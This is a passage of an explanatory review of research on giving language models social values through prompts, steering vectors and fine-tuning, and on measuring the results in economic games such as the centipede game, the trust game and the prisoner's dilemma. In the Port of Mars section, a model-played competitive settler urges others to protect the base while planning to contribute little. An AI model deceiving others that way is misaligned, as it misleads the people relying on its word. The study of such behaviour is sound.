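Later researchers began to replace invented characters with measurements of real people. In the current version of their paper, Horton and colleagues mix selfish agents, fair-minded agents and agents that maximize the total payoff, in the proportions that best match people's choices in one set of games. In a new set of games, the mixture's squared error was about half that of models with no stated priority (0.094 against 0.182).

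Saponara, Abels and colleagues went further in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026) and gave models the SVO profiles of individual people. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to pass or to take three quarters of a growing pot, which ends the game. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. The first player can take 30 and leave 10, or pass and let the second player choose whether to take 60 and leave 20, and so on for up to six decisions.

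The two versions of the game differ only in what happens if nobody ever takes. Both players get nothing in the "zero-end" game, and each gets 140 in the "fair-end" game. In both versions, selfish players who reason back from the last decision should take at the first one.

The human data came from 164 people who played the zero-end game and 162 who played the fair-end game. Their answers to the SVO slider gave 56 distinct profiles. Saponara and colleagues showed each profile to eight models: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 4. The prompt contained the six allocation choices, the resulting angle, its label and an instruction to act accordingly. In half the runs the model played as a participant, and in the other half it predicted what a participant with that profile would do. The researchers switched reasoning off and read the chance of taking from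 the probabilities the model gave to its first word, so the results describe immediate answers without written deliberation.

They then weighted the profiles by how common they were among the people and compared how likely the models and the people were to take. In the fair-end game, the average gap fell from 0.46 without profiles to 0.28 with them. In the zero-end game, it fell from 0.32 to 0.24. The reductions averaged 36 and 25 percent across models.

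In the zero-end game, a player that takes or passes at random, with equal chances, was closer to the human results than six of the eight models were, even after they received profiles. Only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini beat this baseline. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models did. The other models may still have used their profiles, but many of them take or pass almost with certainty, while people vary, and random choice is never very far from varied behaviour.

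A close match with human results doesn't show that a model understood what its assigned values implied. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to the human results in the fair-end game, but it usually failed a comprehension test about the payoffs.

The link between the profiles and the choices is better evidence. Higher SVO angles made passing more likely at every decision except the last one in the zero-end game, where passing would leave both players with nothing. In the fair-end game, the player making the last decision can take 180 and leave the other player 60, or pass so that both get 140. Passing gives a larger total and an equal split, so a prosocial player should pass whether it wants the larger total or the equal split, and a selfish player should take. The table compares these predictions with the chances of taking implied by the curves Saponara and colleagues fitted to all eight models. The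 two angles in the table were among the most common in the human sample, and 8° fits someone who always chooses the most for themselves.

| Last decision | Selfish profile (8°) | Prosocial profile (37°) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-end: should take | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-end: chance of taking | 90% | 93% |
| Fair-end: should take | Yes | No |
| Fair-end: chance of taking | 54% | 33% |

With the prosocial profile, the models changed their move when the payoffs changed, so they weren't just matching the word "prosocial" to passing. But with the selfish profile, they also took much less often in the fair-end game, where they should still have taken every time. The two profiles differed by 21 points in a decision where consistent players would differ by 100. Some of that shortfall may be realistic, because half the runs asked the models to predict what people would do, and people don't follow their SVO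 strictly either.

The models' own SVO was much less steady. With no assigned profile, their slider-test angles were higher on average when they predicted a participant's choices than when they chose for themselves. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when choosing for itself and prosocial when predicting. Listing the options in reverse order lowered the angles on average but raised GPT-5.4's. A model's own angle also didn't predict how it played the centipede game without a profile. An experimenter therefore can't use the slider test as a baseline for measuring how far an instruction moves a model's values. Default play has to be measured in the game itself, and it can change between model versions. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third decision on.

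### SVO angles in Port of Mars

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, tested social value orientation (SVO) in Port of Mars, a more complicated game in which five settlers share a base whose health falls by 25 points each round. Each settler has ten coins a round to spend on repairs or on resources that earn points. Settlers can also use "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the base. If the base's health reaches zero, everyone loses.

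Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five settlers, who had SVO angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees, and received a short explanation of what the angles meant. The table compares the two extremes.

| | −15° (competitive) | 60° (altruistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Coins spent on repairs per round | 3 | 7 |
| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |
| Average points | 10 | 4 |

The base survived in 81 percent of games, more often than in recent experiments with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the angles can't fully override, or that the planning meetings before each round helped. Without the meetings, survival fell to 71 percent. The competitive player sometimes used the meetings to urge others to put the base first, then planned to contribute as little as possible.

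These results show that the model put the angles in the right order, but they can't show whether seven coins is the right amount for 60°, because the events in each round are unpredictable and nobody has worked out the best spending for each angle. The researchers defined the angle in terms of the other players' average payoff, but the prompt mentioned only "the outcomes of others", which could equally mean the total. Every settler, including the altruist, also had the competitive goal of earning more points than the other players, which may have reduced the altruist's spending.

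Slumbers and colleagues also assigned values through trait words and descriptions of priorities. Settlers with traits such as "generous" and "selfless" spent an average of about 41 coins on repairs over the game, against 8 for those with traits such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian". The priorities came from four cultural outlooks that earlier researchers had measured in human players. The model ranked the four groups' use of dirty cards in the same order as the human data. But it exaggerated the difference in repair spending, as with the names of games. Its community-minded settlers spent about twice as much as its individualists, while the human groups spent about the same as each other.

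### Is it only role-play?

A model that acts selfishly after being told to be selfish has followed an instruction or played a part, and the prompts often make the instruction explicit. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which examined whether the beliefs of role-playing models match their conduct in trust games, included the line "Condition your action on your persona profile" in a prompt.

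These tests can measure whether a model can act in line with a stated value, though they can't show what it values when nobody assigns it anything. Phelps and Russell framed their experiment as a test of this ability. Saponara and colleagues conclude that social value orientation profiles are useful because models can map them to choices, even if the models have no stable preferences of their own. This ability matters because people who use models as agents also state priorities in instructions.

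A model that tries to act on its assigned values can still choose an action that doesn't fit them. An instruction to care equally about both players doesn't specify whether to take or pass, so the model has to work that out from the payoffs. Lu and colleagues describe early bargaining simulations in which the main problem was that the models' strategies didn't fit their assigned personalities.

Phelps and Russell argue more broadly that a model has no intrinsic character underneath its roles. They point out that even the familiar helpful assistant typically depends on hidden text at the start of the conversation. If they are right, an assigned value is no less genuine than a default one. But their argument seems to go too far, because training also leaves tendencies that a role may not remove. For example, phi4 and Ministral 3 chose to split under almost any biography they were given.

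The reply to the objection works only if the instruction leaves the model to work out which move to make. A good way to check this is to change the payoffs so that the same value calls for the opposite move, as happens for a prosocial player at the last decision in the two centipede games. This check isn't possible with a character who "retaliates if betrayed", because the description already states the move. Adding vectors to a model's internal activations avoids giving it an order, but the experimenter would still need to check that the model responds to the payoffs.

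### Writing the instruction

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to value everyone's payoff equally. "You are a caring and cooperative person" names a move and leaves the weights open. A more precise version would be:

"A dollar for any other player is worth exactly as much to you as a dollar for yourself. Prefer the outcome with the largest total. It doesn't matter how evenly the money is divided, and a player's past behaviour doesn't change what their dollars are worth."

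This instruction specifies whether the model should use the total or the average, care about equality, and reciprocate. It doesn't specify a move, and the model can still use a betrayal to predict what the partner is likely to do next. The selfish counterpart could be: "You care only about the money you receive. You don't care whether other players gain or lose."

The experiments above suggest some further rules.

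- Remove competing goals from the rest of the prompt, such as "earn as much money as possible". Otherwise a selfish choice by an altruistic player may come from the game's instructions.
- Keep information about the partner, and about the player's past or finances, separate from the values. The experimenter can then change one without changing the other.
- Write several versions of each value, and vary the order and labels of the options. Phelps and Russell used three descriptions for each role and also varied details such as capital letters and the partner's pronoun.
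- Test whether the model understands the payoffs before interpreting its choices.
- Run a no-value control, which is the same game with the value instruction left out. It shows the model's default, which may already be cooperative, and each new version of a model needs its own.
- Add a second control with irrelevant text of about the same length as the value instruction, since even nonsense stories raised contributions.
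- Assign at least one value that calls for a different move from the model's default. If a model already contributes everything, only an instruction that should make it contribute less can show that it is following instructions.

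## Changing a model's values by steering and fine-tuning

A value stated in the prompt remains in the context while the model decides, so the model may only be repeating or obeying it. The strength of an instruction's effect is also hard to control. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama 3.3 70B a choice between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a prize. With no persona, the model started gambling when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Describing it as "barely risky" changed nothing, but "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of 20 to 25 tokens, less than the guaranteed 50.

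Two other methods assign a value without stating it in the prompt. Steering changes the numbers a model computes as it writes, and fine-tuning trains the model further.

### How steering works

Each layer of a model represents every word or word fragment in the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering relies on the finding that some traits correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for such directions, called persona vectors, in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. They built the altruism vector in five steps.

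1. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as giving to charity and helping coworkers.
2. They collected answers to each dilemma under five prompts that encouraged self-sacrifice and five that encouraged self-interest.
3. GPT-4.1 mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100. They kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
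4. They ran Qwen over these answers, averaged its activations across each answer, and took the average difference between the altruistic and self-interested ones. This difference is the vector x.
5. While Qwen played a game, they added a multiple of the vector at layer 20: new activations = old activations + βx.

A positive β pushes the model towards altruism and a negative β pushes it away. The prompt describes only the game, whatever β is.

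### Generosity in six games

Sun and Zhang used the dictator game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and three others. In the ultimatum game, the model proposes a split of $100, and both players get nothing if the partner refuses. In the fishing game, the stock collapses if the two players take more than 100 fish between them. In the apology game, the model has already cost its partner $100 and decides how much to pay back.

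The average gift in the dictator game rose from $15 without steering to $55 at β = 3. Ultimatum offers and apology payments rose too, and the model cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. As β increased from −3 to 3, the word "utility" in the model's dictator game explanations fell from 1.5 uses per response to almost none, while "kind" rose from none to about one. This could mean that the model was reasoning from a different value. But the vector is an average over all the words of altruistic answers, so it might also add altruistic vocabulary without affecting the decision.

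The steering strength β is not an altruism weight w, which would predict giving all or nothing in a plain dictator game. To get a model with a particular w, an experimenter would have to find the β that produces the choices w predicts in one game, then check it in others.

Steering away from altruism worked poorly. The model became slightly more selfish as β fell to −2, but its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again below that. Strong steering in either direction also damaged the responses. The model's stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched into Chinese. Sun and Zhang therefore concentrated on values of β between −3 and 3. They also found that prompts encouraging self-interest produced much the same ratings and activations as no prompt. Qwen may already be close to selfish by default, or selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism inside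 the model.

### Sounding forgiving to a partner who cheated

Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios. In two of them, the model played a trust game with a partner who had earlier returned nothing. The partner had apologized in only one of these two. As β rose, GPT-4.1 mini rated the model's responses as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. At high β, the steered model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and favoured small transfers of around $30 as a cautious first step. Without steering, it was more likely to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and mention the possible gains from investing.

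A player can forgive a partner's betrayal and still send less afterward because it expects to lose money. The costly punishment scenario is a better test of forgiveness. In it, the partner has taken an extra $15 from a shared pool, and the model can pay $5 to make the partner lose $15. There are no later rounds, so the model has no need to protect itself, and a forgiving player should keep its $5. The model's choices became less forgiving in this scenario too.

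They also became less forgiving in a game where the model chose between a partner who had repaid other players eight times out of ten and one who had repaid them two times out of ten. This is weak evidence of a change in forgiveness, because neither partner had wronged the model, and avoiding the less reliable one is simply prudent.

An experimenter who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the forgiveness vector worked. In the apology game, altruism steering produced a milder mismatch between ratings and behavior. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the altruism ratings tripled but the payments rose by only 50%.

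### Steering what the model expects

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's expectations of others, using prompts that were optimistic or pessimistic about how people behave. They then reversed the games so that the model predicted, for example, how much its partner would give. These vectors shifted the predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction.

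Qwen therefore seems to represent "I am generous" and "others are generous" at least partly separately. An experimenter might be able to change r, the return Qwen expects in the trust game, without changing w. A useful next test would be to lower r and see whether Qwen sends less in the trust game but still gives as much in the triple dictator game, where the recipient can't send anything back.

### One vector across several games

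In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two dictator game prompts that differed in one word, "generous" or "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They built a steering vector from 655 of the features that best separated the two prompts.

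This vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games with no persona in the prompt. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 percent when steered towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good moved in the same directions. The vector barely changed the answers to three numerical riddles, so it wasn't just pushing numbers up or down.

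Steering towards selfishness clearly worked here. It also worked in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), which used similar vectors to move open models away from equal splits and towards their own payoff. The failure in Qwen therefore looks specific to that model or vector. It may have happened because Sun and Zhang averaged activations over whole written answers, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared them at the end of the prompt, just before the model chose. Averaging over answers may capture more of how altruistic or forgiving people talk and less of how they decide.

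But the Llama vector doesn't behave like a higher altruism weight either. Zhang and colleagues included a dictator game in which the recipient got only a quarter of what the model gave up. Giving then makes sense only if w is above 0.8, yet steering towards generosity still increased giving. It also made the model demand more as the responder in the ultimatum game. A player who wants the largest total should accept any offer, because refusing destroys the money, so higher demands suggest a concern for fairness or equality.

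Fan and colleagues, by contrast, labelled accepted offers as "high altruism" when they trained their altruism vector, although a selfish responder would also accept any positive offer. Two vectors called "altruism" can therefore steer a model in opposite directions in the same game.

### Turning a utility function into training data

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the effect persists from one prompt to the next. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* describes two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, one self-interested and one partly Kantian. The Kantian version is meant to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Its utility is

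U = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given how it expects the partner to play) + κ × (own payoff if the partner used the same strategy),

with κ = 0.5. Setting κ to 0 gives the self-interested version. Unlike w, κ puts no weight on the partner's payoff.

The training examples all came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. The researchers assumed that partners would behave like people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated 33 percent of the time when moving first, 28 percent in reply to cooperation and 11 percent in reply to defection. They worked out the best strategy for each set of payoffs.

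Suppose T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. A self-interested player who moves first expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second, it defects whatever the first player did, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. The Kantian player also cooperates when it moves first, but when it moves second, it returns cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator would earn it 9 extra points, but if both players did this, they would average 62 points across the two roles, compared with 81 if both returned cooperation.

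The researchers trained each version on 400 examples, each with the calculation and the answer. In 80 percent of them, they chose payoffs that would lead the intended type of player to act differently from other types, such as a pure altruist. The table compares the results with the original GPT-4o and with what a self-interested player should do.

| Choice | Self-interested theory | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
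|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 0% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepts 15 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game, where refusing pays 10 | 100% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Training changed the self-interested version's behaviour in all three games, but its self-interest only partly carried over from the game it trained on to the other two. In the training game, it learned never to return cooperation. In the trust game, where repaying also costs the receiver money, it still repaid more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, it acted less self-interestedly than the original model, rejecting an offer worth more than it would get by refusing.

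The Kantian version did respond to payoffs. With T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, players who always return cooperation get 45 each, while players who cooperate first and defect second average 50. A Kantian should therefore defect after a partner cooperates, and the model's rate of returning cooperation fell to 32 percent. But when R was 55, the model always returned cooperation, although the formula still favors defecting. The model predicted that 90 percent of partners would cooperate first. Defecting against them would gain it an average of 15.75 points across the two roles, while each player would lose only 5 if everyone did the same, and the formula weights this gain and loss equally at κ = 0.5.

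The researchers also tried describing the two characters in the prompt without any training. Both descriptions produced high cooperation that varied little with the payoffs. However, the comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because the training examples contained full calculations while the prompts contained no formula or weights.

In a test outside the original games, the models set prices for two competing firms. The competitive equilibrium price was 1.47. If both firms charged the same price, each would earn the most at 1.93, so Kantian reasoning should push prices up. The Kantian version instead charged less than both the self-interested version and the original GPT-4o. When the prompt encouraged competition, it often charged slightly less than 1.47. It may have learned a general idea of moral behaviour, in which overcharging customers is wrong, rather than the Kantian formula.

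### Training with moral rewards

An earlier project used rewards instead of worked examples. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma 2 2B on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner. After each move, the model received a score, and the training made high-scoring moves more likely. They compared four rewards:

- **Selfish:** the model's own points.
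- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together, which corresponds to w = 0.5.
- **Norm-based:** a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, and otherwise nothing.
- **Mixed:** the model's own points, with the same penalty.

The prompt labeled the moves "action1" and "action2", never mentioned cooperation, and included an instruction to get the highest possible score under every reward. The selfish model learned to defect. A selfish player who valued future rounds would cooperate with tit-for-tat, so the reward seems to have taught the model to maximize only its points in the current round. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the norm-based model almost never defected against a cooperator. In another experiment, models trained on the selfish reward for 500 rounds of learning partly unlearned their selfish play after switching to a moral reward.

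Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other two-player games. The norm-based model still avoided defecting against cooperators. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in a game where defecting would have produced the larger total payoff. It had learned to cooperate in the training game, where cooperating did produce the larger total, and it kept cooperating when the payoffs changed. The trained models coped with new labels for the actions but couldn't adapt when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2".

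*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the moral strategies generalize. It also argues that both Tennant's work and the GPT-4o project aligned the models' outputs but ignored their reasoning. This second criticism applies better to Tennant's models, which had to answer with only a label. The GPT-4o examples taught a method of calculation, even if the models didn't always apply it.

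A 2026 successor, *Pedagogical Games*, tested transfer to much less similar settings. Training on purely numerical games with moral rewards reduced a model's harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments, but only when the games were repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, the kind Tennant and colleagues used, did not transfer in this way.

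### Choosing between the methods

| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Can state a value exactly, but small changes in wording can have large effects | Adjustable strength, but no direct link to w | Can start from an exact formula, though the model may learn it imperfectly |
| Transfer to new games | Easy to reuse, but the model has to work out the right move each time | Similar shifts in several one-shot games | Lasts without reminders, but may carry over a habit instead of the value |
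| Side effects | The trace can repeat the instruction | Incoherent text at high strength, and talk that departs from action | Changes behaviour outside the games, for better or worse |
| Access needed | Ordinary use of the model | The model's internal activations | The weights, or a provider's training service |

Steering isn't always more precise than prompting. In Fan and colleagues' lottery, steering moved the point at which the model began to gamble to about 75 tokens, and stronger steering moved it to between 65 and 70, while prompts with worked examples barely moved it. In the ultimatum game, however, varying the examples gradually moved the smallest offer the model would accept from about 10 tokens to 40. Cook and colleagues found that steering affected how models divided money more than personas did, but was less effective in a job-search task with a sequence of decisions. This is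 a reason to be cautious about using steering vectors in repeated games, where past betrayals matter most.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to damage a model's other abilities. The two GPT-4o versions resisted attempts to bypass their safety training better than the original did, and answered factual questions about as well. But Tennant and colleagues found that their models sometimes followed the same pattern of choices as in the game when an unrelated prompt offered the labels "action1" and "action2" without any payoffs. Experimenters should therefore test fine-tuned models on tasks unrelated to the game.

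### What they say about the model people use

Prompting tests the model in its normal form, so its results apply most directly to users who give the model similar instructions.

If steering changes a model's choices, the model contains a direction that can affect them, but it may not rely on that direction in ordinary use, when nobody adds an altruism vector. An experimenter can investigate whether it does by measuring the activations without changing them, as Sun and Zhang did when they compared prompts. Outside researchers can't steer closed models or take these measurements because they don't have access to the activations.

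A fine-tuned model's behaviour shows what the training can produce, but it applies directly to ordinary use only if someone deploys that version. The original model and any related models still need their own tests. Without extra training, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the games where GPT-4o nearly always did, except when responding to ultimatum offers.

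## Setting up betrayal and the model's memory of it

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with that partner again. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in 2025, and later papers often cite it as evidence that language models can be unforgiving.

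The follow-up tests make that reading less certain. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the currency made no difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. GPT-4 knew how many rounds there would be, so a selfish player should defect throughout, even if never betrayed. Its refusal to cooperate could have been a grudge or self-interest.

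In one version, GPT-4 did forgive. After the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3, the first round in which it could see that its partner had resumed cooperating. The remark gives a selfish player no new reason to cooperate, so GPT-4 was probably doing more than maximizing its points. But it may have taken the remark as a hint to forgive. An experimenter could test this by making the same remark but having the partner always defect. A model that treats the remark as information should soon conclude that the defections aren't mistakes.

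An assigned value doesn't necessarily keep a model cooperating after a betrayal. In the five-round games of *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), a model told to be fair almost always cooperated in the first round. After a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperated again only about 2 percent of the time. The instruction didn't specify whether fairness includes cooperating with a partner who has defected, so the model may still have been following it.

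Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more forgiveness. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100-round games against partners that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. The researchers measured retaliation as the share of unprovoked defections that a model answered with an immediate defection. They scored a model as less forgiving if it kept defecting after its partner resumed cooperating. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily and seldom retaliated when the partner defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated.

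These results are compatible with Akata's, since both the models and the pattern of betrayal were different. How to judge them depends on what counts as good play. A random partner ignores what the model does, so cooperating can't influence its later moves. With the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, defecting earns exactly one more point than cooperating in every round. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run, and Llama 3 arguably followed that instruction better than the two forgiving models.

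### Why researchers script the partner

If two copies of a model play each other and cooperation breaks down in round 20, the first copy may have defected because the second defected in round 19, but the second may have been responding to the first copy's move in round 18. The cooperation rate then mixes the model's response to betrayal with the partner's response to the model. With a scripted partner, the experimenter knows why the partner defected. If the script is a fixed list of moves, every run also contains the same betrayal at the same point, so a difference between selfish and altruistic copies must come from the copies.

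The drawback of a fixed list, as with Fontana's random partners, is that nothing the model does affects the partner, so a selfish model that works this out should defect. A reactive rule such as tit-for-tat gives a selfish model a reason to repair the relationship, but a model that defects early will see a different history from one that doesn't.

An invented history avoids this problem. The experimenter writes the first nine rounds, shows them to the model as a record, and lets it play from round ten against a partner that responds to its moves. Every copy of the model starts from the same past, and its choices can still affect how the partner treats it in later rounds. However, the record has to include moves that the model supposedly made. A model that would have defected in round 2 may read that it cooperated nine times and continue the pattern. A record of how the partner treated other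 people doesn't require invented moves by the model, but then the partner hasn't betrayed the model itself.

### Writing the betrayal

How much a single defection should matter depends on the rest of the record. One simple way to estimate the chance that a partner will cooperate next is to add one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection to the record and take the share of cooperation. If the record is a single defection, the estimate is 1/3. After one defection and nine cooperations, it is 10/12, or 83 percent. In CoopEval's trust game, a selfish sender playing a single round should cooperate if the chance that the receiver will cooperate is above 1/2, so it should refuse in the first case and cooperate in the second.

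This forecast does not depend on the order of the rounds, so a model that treats its partner as following a fixed rule should react the same way to a defection in round 1 as to one in round 10. If it instead treats partners as able to change, it should give more weight to the later defection, which may be the start of a new pattern. The experimenter can test this by moving the defection to different rounds while keeping the total the same. The spacing of repeated betrayals also needs care, because five defections in a row suggest a change of strategy, while five scattered ones look more like noise.

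To script an accidental defection, the experimenter can tell the model that a particular defection was a mistake, or can announce before the game that moves sometimes go wrong. The second version tests more, because the model has to judge from the record of play whether the defections look like accidents.

An experimenter can test the effect of an apology by adding one to the record in only some scenarios, as Sun and Zhang did. But an apology costs the partner nothing, so a partner who plans to cheat again would send one too. A partner who also pays something back gives the model more information. A full design would cross apology with repayment, giving four otherwise identical histories.

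When the game ends also matters, since selfish players have no reason to rebuild trust if no rounds remain in which to use it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) ran its repeated prisoner's dilemma with a number of rounds known to the players and with an arbitrary number. Comparing the two can show whether a model refuses to forgive only because it expects the game to end.

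Finally, the model has to understand the record of past rounds. Fontana and colleagues asked their models about the rules, each player's move in a given round, and the running scores. Most accuracy rates were between 80 and 100 percent, but Llama 2 struggled to count moves and points until the prompt supplied the totals. Without such a check, researchers could mistake a model that has lost track of the defections for a forgiving one. Fontana and colleagues also used a partner that always defected to compare how many past rounds to show. They reasoned that a model that understood the record should end up defecting too.

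### A partner who always defects

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models with the two simplest scripts. In their simulation, MoralSim, a model plays a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game with one partner, who always cooperates or always defects. The game has a neutral version and three moral settings:

- **Contract:** two business partners have promised to report their earnings honestly and share them.
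- **Privacy:** two rival AI companies decide whether to protect users' private data.
- **Environment:** two rival makers of household cleaner decide whether to make their product safe.

Half the runs add a survival condition, under which a model that earns less than 20 in any month goes bankrupt and the game ends. Each model played each of the 32 combinations five times. The prompts set no explicit goal, and the model could see the events of the last three rounds and its own reflections on them.

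The rate of moral choices ranged from 7.9 percent for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini in the moral settings, and from 0 to 34 percent in the neutral versions. In the public goods game, this rate is the share of the required amount that the model paid.

To show the partner's separate effect, the table averages the results over the three moral settings, with and without the survival condition.

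| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating partner | Prisoner's dilemma, defecting partner | Public goods, cooperating partner | Public goods, defecting partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 54% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 44% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 15% | 98% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 27% | 86% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 28% | 5% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 6% | 78% | 31% |
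| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 16% | 49% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 50% | 9% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1% | 1% | 25% | 5% |

Across all nine models and both games, the defecting partner lowered the rate of moral choices from 50 to 33 percent. The effect was largest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Backmann and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict each model's choices. The partner was the most important factor for Claude, but for GPT-4o-mini it mattered much less than the game or the contract setting.

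In the prisoner's dilemma, four models acted slightly more morally with the defector. The payoffs may be part of the reason. Suppose two companies sell household cleaner to 88 customers. If both use the safe formula, each gets 44. If only one uses the harmful formula, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both use it, they get 30 each. By using the safe formula, the model gives up 22 customers when its partner cooperates, but only 8 when its partner defects. So a defecting partner gives the model a bad history, but also reduces what it loses by acting morally.

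The public goods game is a cleaner test. In the moral settings, the players split the pool equally and it isn't multiplied, so the model loses half of every unit it contributes, whatever its partner does. The average contribution still fell from 73 to 47 percent. The risk of bankruptcy can't explain this drop, because contributions also fell from 80 to 51 percent in the runs without the survival condition.

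Whether the models were right to cut their contributions depends on who loses. In the contract setting, where contributions fell from 96 to 61 percent, the loser is the partner who has already broken the contract. Many people would say that this releases the model from its own promise. Contributions also fell from 58 to 36 percent in the privacy setting and from 64 to 44 percent in the environmental one. There, the users or the environment lose too, although they haven't betrayed anyone. A model with a steady concern for them would have no reason to protect them less because a competitor does.

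### How much of the past the model sees

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of past rounds that models could see, from 0 to 80. It tested seven open models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, CoopEval's trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points, and both receive the lower claim. The player who claimed less also gets a bonus of 2 and the other loses 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.

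Each model played against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds, three times at each memory length. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 99 percent and included instructions to maximize long-run payoff and to reason in writing before choosing. When another round is that likely, even selfish players have good reason to cooperate with a partner who returns cooperation.

Cooperation declined with longer memory in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of the results.

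| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
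| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Most models cooperated little with no memory, which makes sense because they couldn't reward or punish anyone. Two rounds of memory were often enough to support cooperation, and longer records usually hurt cooperation or made no difference. Gemma's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.59 points a round with two rounds of memory to 5.19 with 80. Mutual cooperation would have earned 10 points a round, and mutual defection 4.

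The 18 declines vary in size, and one of them, Mistral-7B in the trust game, was hardly a change at all. The other ten combinations of model and game stayed highly cooperative whenever the models could see at least two rounds. The same model could do well in one game and badly in another, as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some models' poor reading of long prompts doesn't fully explain the declines.

All the partners were live copies, so these rates describe the behavior of pairs and groups rather than one model's response to betrayal. If one copy defects by chance, the other may retaliate, and a long memory retains both moves for the next 80 rounds. Small early differences can then grow, and some averages combine very different runs. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation in the public goods game averaged 46 percent at 80 rounds, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

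### Isolating the cause

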